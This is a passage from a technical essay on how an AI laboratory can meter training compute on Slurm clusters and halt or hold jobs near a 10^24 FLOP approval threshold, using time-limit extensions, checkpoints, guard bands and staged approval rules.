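- Slurm applies its default decay in small steps every five minutes, as users explain in *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage*, so it also affects a job that is still running. If only the example job counted toward the group's total, the counter would show about 372,000 GPU-hours after 14 days, not 688,128. A group limit of 624,000 would never stop the job. The single-job limit doesn't have this problem because Slurm calculates it from the job's start time.
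- Schoenfelder (2021), in *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?*, had set the half-life to zero in order to give past usage less weight, but learned from Slurm's support staff that this keeps all past usage until the next reset.
- Resets can come in the middle of a run. With a monthly reset, the group's total returns to zero on the first of the month, even if the example job is on day 12.
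- When a group reaches its limit, SchedMD says that Slurm kills all the group's running jobs that use the limited resource. A large training job could therefore end its colleagues' experiments along with itself.
- The function skips energy, so an administrator can't use it to halt a job that has used a certain amount of electricity.

Slurm's documentation also says that lowering a limit doesn't cancel running jobs. Outside safe mode, however, the code appears to compare each job with the current limit. A laboratory that plans to stop jobs by lowering their limits should first test whether this works.

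It should test the counter too. *RawUsage 0??* (Leopold, 2021) described a cluster whose accumulated usage stayed at zero although individual job records showed usage. A limit based on that counter would never have stopped a job. In the support ticket *Account violating its GrpTRESMins=billing limit*, a site reported that an account had used 1.575 billion units in January 2022 against an allowance of 1.5 billion. A five-minute delay can't explain a 5% overrun, which would mean another 15 hours of training for the example job.

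Other schedulers may count differently. The accounting system described in Flux Framework's *Job Usage Calculation* charges only completed jobs, so Thompson's first account would be right on a Flux cluster. The usage totals could be used to stop the next job in a chain but not the current one.

### A halt that still works when the meter fails

A meter that has to send a stop command can't stop the job if the meter crashes. The laboratory can avoid this problem by using the job's time limit, which ends the job unless someone extends the limit.

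The scheduler first gives the job only the time it would need to reach the threshold at peak rate, which is 5.7 days for the example. After each reading, the meter moves the time limit:

new time limit = time of the reading + (T − C) ÷ (N × H)

If the meter took its first reading just before day 5.7, the job would have performed 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The remaining 5.5 × 10^23 would take at least another 3.1 days, even with every accelerator running at its peak rate, so the meter could safely extend the time limit to about day 8.9. The next extension would be 1.7 days, and later ones would be shorter. With readings every ten minutes, the job would stop just before day 12.7.

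If the meter breaks or somebody switches it off, nothing extends the limit and the job ends before it can cross the threshold. The user loses some time but can resume from a checkpoint. Extensions don't need a new approval because they never allow more compute than the original threshold. Only the meter and the people who control it should be able to extend the limit.

This protects against missing readings but not against false ones. If the counters read five points too low, the meter will let the job run too long.

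### Pausing, requeueing or killing

When the total reaches the threshold, the scheduler can pause the job, return it to the queue or kill it. The choice determines who can use the chips while the approvers decide and what the job needs to restart.

| | Pause | Requeue and hold | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips | Stay with the job, idle | Go to other jobs | Go to other jobs |
| Work lost | None, if nothing fails during the pause | Steps since the last checkpoint | Steps since the last checkpoint |
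| After approval | Training continues from the same step | The same job starts again when enough chips are free | The user submits a new job |
| Main weakness | Expensive if approvers are slow | Must not restart without approval | The user has to set up the run again |

Halting a job should begin with a checkpoint. A few minutes before the job is projected to cross the threshold, the meter can signal the program to finish its current step and save. The meter shouldn't wait indefinitely for confirmation, because a program that never confirms would keep running.

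If the program ignores the request but saves a checkpoint every hour anyway, halting it loses at most one hour of training. On the example's chips, that is 2,048 GPU-hours, or about 0.3% of the GPU-hours requested for the job. A program that saves only once a day could lose 7%.

Slurm can give a program a grace period to prepare for a stop, but the default is zero, and SchedMD describes the grace period only for preemption, in which the scheduler stops a job to make room for a more urgent one. A laboratory shouldn't expect it to help a job that Slurm kills at a usage limit, so the meter should send its own warning.

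A paused job is the quickest to resume because the model stays in the chips' memory, but it wastes 2,048 GPU-hours for every hour the approvers take. A typical restart of Reflection's Beam run took about an hour, including the return to normal speed. Pausing therefore makes sense when the approvers are about to answer, but requeueing wastes less compute when the wait is likely to last more than about an hour.

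A requeued job needs a hold that only the approvers can remove. Otherwise it could start again as soon as chips became free, since Slurm doesn't repeat its submission check. The laboratory's ledger must also carry over the job's previous compute total, because Slurm would presumably restart the count for its single-job limit at zero.

Killing the job is the simplest method and the best fallback. It also suits a run that the approvers have refused. When an honest user only needs approval, killing the job adds work without making the laboratory safer, because the same checkpoint still exists after the job is requeued.

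### Is a halt at the threshold too late?

By day 12.7, the example job has used 91% of the GPU-hours it requested, so stopping it then would save the laboratory little chip time for better projects. As with late instalments, the approvers would also find it hard to refuse after 12 days of work.

Early warning removes much of this problem. After the first day, the meter's readings can show that the job is on course to cross the threshold, and the approvers can review the run while it continues. If they refuse on day 3, the job will have performed 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold.

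The laboratory can also make the warning binding, for instance by halting any job whose user hasn't asked for approval within three days of it. The example job would then stop on day 4 at about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This prevents a user from ignoring the warning and presenting the approvers with an almost finished run. A job projected to cross the threshold only hours before its time limit is a harder case, because a slight slowdown could mean it ends without crossing.

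The checkpoint is a more serious problem. If the example job's planned length were 2.3 trillion tokens, it would be 96% complete when it reached the threshold, counting the operations for attention. The model saved at that point would probably be almost as capable as the finished one, so someone who wanted to steal or misuse it wouldn't need the rest of the training.

Metering can't undo this, but the laboratory can store the checkpoint where only the approvers can release it, and use the ledger to block any new job that would continue the training without approval. These measures don't help if someone copied an earlier checkpoint, such as one from day 11. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to restrict checkpoints from the first warning, which would also make it harder for an honest team to test its model during training.

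Another reply to this objection is that a model halted at 10^24 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which the laboratory's rule lets anyone train without approval. If the approvers find the halted checkpoint alarming, they should lower the threshold. This reply fails when the meter reads too low, because the checkpoint may then have been trained with much more compute than the rule was meant to allow.

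If approvers would refuse a run on principle, for example because nobody has planned how to secure the model, only a check at submission lets them stop it before a model exists.

### Who pays for idle chips?

The amount of compute wasted by waiting depends mostly on when the job crosses the threshold. If the example job crosses at 6 p.m. on a Friday and stays paused until the approvers return at 9 a.m. on Monday, its chips stand idle for 63 hours. That wastes 129,000 GPU-hours, about 19% of the original request and twice the 64,000 needed to finish the run. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the idle weekend costs about $258,000.

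Seeking approval while the job runs usually avoids a halt. If the approvers agree after the warning but before the job reaches the threshold, the meter raises the job's allowance and the job keeps running. The meter should check for approval immediately before halting the job, so that it doesn't stop one that has already been approved.

If the approvers haven't answered, the scheduler can requeue the job and give its chips to other jobs. Short jobs are best because they free the chips soon after a decision. If the scheduler instead starts a week-long job on half of the chips, the example run may have to wait a week for 2,048 free H100s, even if the approvers agree sooner.

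## What should happen when the estimate is close to the threshold?

A meter can measure a job's total compute only as the job runs, so the scheduler still has to decide at submission whether the job may start without approval. The simplest configuration-based estimate for the example job is 9.66 × 10^23 FLOP, 3.4% below the threshold. None of the estimates so far is accurate enough for a 3.4% gap to be strong evidence that the job will stay below the threshold. The laboratory needs a rule for such jobs that balances the risk of letting a job above the threshold start without approval against the risk of requiring approval for a job below it.

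### Two errors and who pays for them

An estimate close to the threshold can lead to two errors. A missed crossing occurs when a job starts without approval and then crosses the threshold. A needless hold occurs when the scheduler sends a job to the approvers although it would have stayed below the threshold. Laboratories that test products against a limit can make the same two errors, which ISO/IEC (2012), in a guide to measurement uncertainty, calls the consumer's risk (accepting a bad item) and the producer's risk (rejecting a good one).

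A needless hold delays the user and takes up the approvers' time. It doesn't have to leave chips idle, because a job has no chips allocated to it until it starts. Users can often avoid the delay by asking for approval while they are still preparing the job. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run whether it will exceed a compute threshold. If there are too many needless holds, though, the approvers may stop reading the requests.

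A job that crosses the threshold without being caught doesn't harm the user who submitted it, but it does harm the rest of the laboratory, and possibly people outside it, because a model now exists that nobody agreed to. Exceeding the threshold by 1% is hardly a concern, but ending at twice the threshold may be. Since the user supplies much of the information behind the estimate and suffers only from needless holds, honest mistakes will probably make the estimate too low, and dishonest ones certainly will.

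### The margins that official and industry texts accept

The European Commission allows a 30% margin, measured from the reported figure, because developers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. It expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

With a 30% margin, the example job's estimate of 9.66 × 10^23 FLOP becomes a range from 6.8 × 10^23 to 1.26 × 10^24. The threshold lies well inside that range, so we can't tell from the estimate alone whether the job needs approval. A developer could also report a run of exactly 10^24 FLOP as anything from 7.7 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24 and stay within the margin.

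The Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance is much narrower. It covers small terms that a developer leaves out of the formula, such as normalization layers or the network that assigns tokens to experts, but not errors from guessing utilization. The user in the example couldn't leave out attention, because it adds 7.7%. With attention, the estimate is 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 5% error in either direction gives a range from 9.9 × 10^23 to 1.09 × 10^24, which still includes the threshold.

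Making two estimates may not settle a close case. Erben and colleagues show a comparison of 23 models for which both methods were possible, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend reporting both estimates and using their harmonic mean as the final figure. That may suit a regulator, but the harmonic mean lies closer to the lower estimate. For estimates of 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP it is 8 × 10^23, so a user could get a job under the threshold by understating only one. An approval rule should use the higher estimate until somebody has explained the difference.

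### How likely is the example job to cross?

The probability that a job will exceed the threshold is more informative than a margin. Suppose the scheduler has only the hardware request, which fixes the GPU-hours at 688,128, and the laboratory is 90% confident that utilization will be between 30% and 50%. Let utilization follow a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a quantity that is always positive and whose errors are proportional to its size.

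The median is the geometric mean of the two ends:

√(0.30 × 0.50) ≈ 0.387

At that utilization the job performs 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On a bell curve, 90% of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

s = ln(0.50 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.155

The job crosses the threshold if utilization exceeds 40.8%. That point is

ln(0.408 ÷ 0.387) ÷ 0.155 ≈ 0.34

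standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is about 37%.

If the scheduler only compared the median estimate with the threshold, it would let this job start. Testing laboratories call that rule simple acceptance. TÜV Rheinland warns that its chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% when a result lies at the limit.

The alternative is a guard band, a margin below the threshold within which the scheduler treats a job as if it had crossed. To keep the chance of a missed crossing at or below 5%, the band has to begin where the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate:

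10^24 × e^(−1.645 × 0.155) ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) includes worked examples of the same kind of rule, which accepts an item only if the probability of false acceptance is below a set maximum.

The laboratory could skip this calculation and enforce the 5% rule with a cap of about 562,000 H100-hours, because the rule gives the same result as assuming that every job runs at 50% utilization, the top of the range.

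The table shows how the guard band grows as the laboratory accepts less risk. The last column assumes that the laboratory receives 20 jobs with estimates between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Accepted chance of a missed crossing | Guard band begins at | Longest job on 2,048 H100s | Jobs in the band, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no guard band) | 10^24 FLOP | 14.8 days | 0 |
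| 10% | 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 12.1 days | 1.7 |
| 5% | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 11.4 days | 2.2 |
| 1% | 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 10.3 days | 3.1 |
| None | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.7 days | 8.2 |

The last row is the ceiling at the 16-bit peak rate. Lowering the risk from 5% to 1% adds about one request for every 20 jobs, which seems a small increase, while removing the risk completely adds six.

The accepted chance of a missed crossing should depend on how much worse a missed crossing is than a needless hold. At the lower edge of the 5% band, 19 out of 20 held jobs would have stayed below the threshold, so holding them makes sense only if a missed crossing is at least 19 times as bad as a needless hold. That is easy to believe when the approvers can clear a harmless job in a few minutes, but less so if they meet once a month.

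Researchers who try to detect training from electrical readings choose the false-alarm rate first. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* sets it at 5% and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* at 1%, and both then measure how much training they detect. An outside inspector has good reason to do this, since a false alarm could mean a false accusation. Inside a laboratory, a false alarm only leads to a request for a signature, so the laboratory should set the rate of missed crossings first.

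Both papers also set their limits from data, without assuming a bell curve, and a laboratory could do the same. It would divide each past run's metered total by its estimate at submission, then take the 95th percentile of those ratios. If that were 1.25, the guard band would begin at 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP. With only 20 past runs, though, the 95th percentile is roughly the second-largest ratio, so one unusual run could move the band substantially.

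The 30% to 50% range is a judgement. If the laboratory used 20% to 60%, which Erben and colleagues call typical, the example's chance of crossing would fall to 31% because the median would be lower, but the guard band would begin earlier, at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Good records can narrow the guard band. If the team's past runs averaged 40% with the smaller spread in NVIDIA's records, 0.4 percentage points, the chance of crossing would be about 2%. With the larger spread, 9.1 points, it would be 46%.

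### What uncertain running time adds

So far the job has run for exactly 14 days. If a crash or a late change of plan could lead the user to continue in another job, the length of the run is uncertain too. Suppose that the user is 90% confident it will take between 10 and 20 days in total. The standard deviation of the logarithm of running time is then 0.211. When the two uncertainties are independent, their squares add:

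√(0.155² + 0.211²) ≈ 0.262

The 5% guard band now begins at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^23, and the run has a 44% chance of crossing the threshold.

When a run stops after a fixed number of tokens, the inputs to the calculation aren't independent, so the calculation exaggerates the uncertainty. The configuration-based estimate is the better guide for such a run.

A job might also finish early and use less compute, but the laboratory shouldn't lower the estimate to account for this, for the same reason that the approval decision uses the full time limit. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report a minimum and a maximum planned duration, but only the maximum should count for approval.

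### A rule in stages

The laboratory doesn't need a careful estimate for every job. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that firms may start with a hardware-based estimate (chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak rate) to narrow down which models need attention, then use the more precise formula where the result warrants it. An approval rule can use the same two stages and add a third for jobs near the threshold.

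Let T be the threshold, M the metered total of the earlier jobs in the same run, and E the estimate for the new job.

1. The scheduler adds the new job's hardware ceiling to M. If the sum is below T, the job starts. This clears nearly everything on an ordinary cluster.
2. For the remaining jobs, the scheduler calculates E from the configuration. If M + 1.3 × E is below T, the job starts, and the meter watches it in case the configuration was wrong.
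3. If M + 1.3 × E reaches T but M + E does not, the job is in the guard band. The user can ask for approval or accept a metered ceiling, which halts the job before the threshold.
4. If M + E reaches T, the job needs approval before it starts.

The factor of 1.3 is the Commission's margin. For a new run, where M is zero, it puts the start of the guard band at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The 5% rule happens to give the same starting point, so the laboratory has only one band to explain. The laboratory could justify a factor closer to 1.05 for dense models trained with its standard software, because the configuration then determines most of the total.

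The margin applies only to E because the meter has already measured M. A run that has used 9 × 10^23 FLOP and needs another 5 × 10^22 is therefore outside the guard band, even though its estimated total is 9.5 × 10^23. This assumes the meter is accurate. If its readings could be 10% low, the laboratory should raise M accordingly.

A metered ceiling needs a margin for the same reason. If hardware counters could show 40% utilization when the true figure is 45%, the meter has to halt the job at a reading of 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP to be sure the true total stays under 10^24. A user who expects to need 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP would probably lose the last day of training, so it would be better to ask for approval at the start. The metered ceiling is mainly useful for jobs between 7.7 and 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and for jobs whose total nobody can estimate.

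The staged approach has a precedent in product testing. iTeh's *Statistical methods*, a page about a standard for checking products against specified requirements, describes a two-stage assessment in which the second stage reduces the risk of a wrong decision. But according to BSI's description of the scope, the standard gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. The laboratory has to write those rules itself, and should do so before the first disputed job arrives.

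### Four jobs under the same rules

The example job is an easy case in some respects. It is dense, it uses one number format and it has a planned end. The comparison below adds three invented jobs on H100s:

- The mixture-of-experts job trains a model of DeepSeek-V3's design on 2.4 trillion tokens in 8-bit arithmetic. It requests 2,048 chips for 10 days and runs at the speed DeepSeek reported.
- The reinforcement learning job continues training the example model on 1,024 chips for 30 days. It has no fixed number of steps, and its overall utilization is 15.5%.
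- The chain is the example run again, split into one-day jobs.

The example run and the chain both work at 942 tokens per second on each chip, or 43.1% utilization with attention included.

| Job | Strict cap on GPU-hours | Configuration-based estimate | Metering | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example job | 688,128: needs approval | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP: needs approval | Halts on day 13.3, with 96% of training done | Needs approval before it starts |
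| Mixture-of-experts, 8-bit | 491,520: needs approval | 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP: passes | No halt; ends on day 8.8 | Starts without approval |
| Open-ended reinforcement learning | 737,280: needs approval | No total to calculate | No halt; about 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP after 30 days | Starts if the user accepts a metered ceiling, otherwise needs approval |
| Chain of one-day jobs | 49,152 each: all pass | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP each: all pass | Halts the fourteenth job, if the ledger links them | The thirteenth job is in the guard band and the fourteenth needs approval |

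The cap gives the right result for the example job but would hold two others unnecessarily. The mixture-of-experts job fares worst, since it requests three and a half times the 8-bit cap of 140,000 GPU-hours. Its configuration puts it well below the threshold, provided the scheduler counts active parameters.

A plausibility check that reviews every job below 20% utilization would still flag this one, because its implied utilization is 17% of the 8-bit peak. That is 34% of the 16-bit peak, which is ordinary, so the laboratory has to set the limit separately for each number format.

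For the reinforcement learning job, the scheduler has no E to put into the second stage. Its hardware ceiling is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far above the threshold, although it will probably use less than half the threshold. Here the metered ceiling is worth most, because it works like a first instalment and lets the job start at once. (If the starting model had taken more than 10^25 FLOP, the lower threshold of 10^23 for further training would apply, and the job would need approval from the beginning.)

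With a ledger, the first eleven jobs in the chain pass based on their ceilings alone. The twelfth goes to the second stage, which clears it because M + 1.3 × E is 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The thirteenth is stopped because the sum is just over 10^24 FLOP. An honest user would have declared the whole run in the first job and asked for approval then, so the late stop mostly affects people who didn't plan ahead or didn't want to ask.

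### Does a published guard band only move the line?

One objection is that users will learn where the guard band begins and plan their jobs to stay just below it. The laboratory's threshold would then drop to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP in practice, with the same crowding and arguments as before.

Users will probably try to get their estimates below the guard band, and how they do it matters. Someone who cuts a job from 9.9 × 10^23 to 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP by requesting fewer days has really made the job smaller. On the assumptions above, its chance of crossing the threshold falls from 47% to 4%. Crowding just below the guard band is harmless, unlike crowding just below the threshold, because the band leaves room for the estimates to be wrong.

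Users could lower the estimate without changing the job, for instance by assuming a lower utilization or leaving out a phase with long texts. Casper and colleagues warn of "creative compliance" when the rules for counting are loose. They still think regulators or standards bodies could publish tolerable error margins, and they want developers to justify their estimates in itemized reports that others can audit. A laboratory can keep such a report very short, since the meter will later show whether the estimate was right. If one team's jobs keep ending 25% above their estimates, the scheduler can give that team a wider guard band.

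Keeping the band secret would achieve little. Users find out which jobs the scheduler holds, so if an edge of the band lies between 5 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, they can locate it to within 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP with five trial submissions. Secrecy would also annoy honest users, who couldn't plan around the approvers' calendar.

Random review works better, because knowing about it doesn't help anyone avoid it. Suppose the laboratory also sends the approvers one in ten jobs, chosen at random, between 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the start of the band. If a user runs five jobs in that range, there is a 41% chance that the approvers will review at least one. The reviews would also show how many jobs just below the band have honest estimates, which the laboratory can't learn from the held jobs alone.

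No guard band, including one that moves the threshold by 23%, helps against someone who gets the capability they want with less training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more compute when the model answers questions.

The threshold will also need to move as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and that any fixed threshold will catch more models every year. A laboratory whose runs grow at a similar pace would also see more jobs in its guard band each year. It should then raise the threshold or add approvers. Narrowing the band would also reduce the number of requests, but the laboratory would miss more jobs that cross the threshold, even though nobody had decided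 that missing them was less serious.
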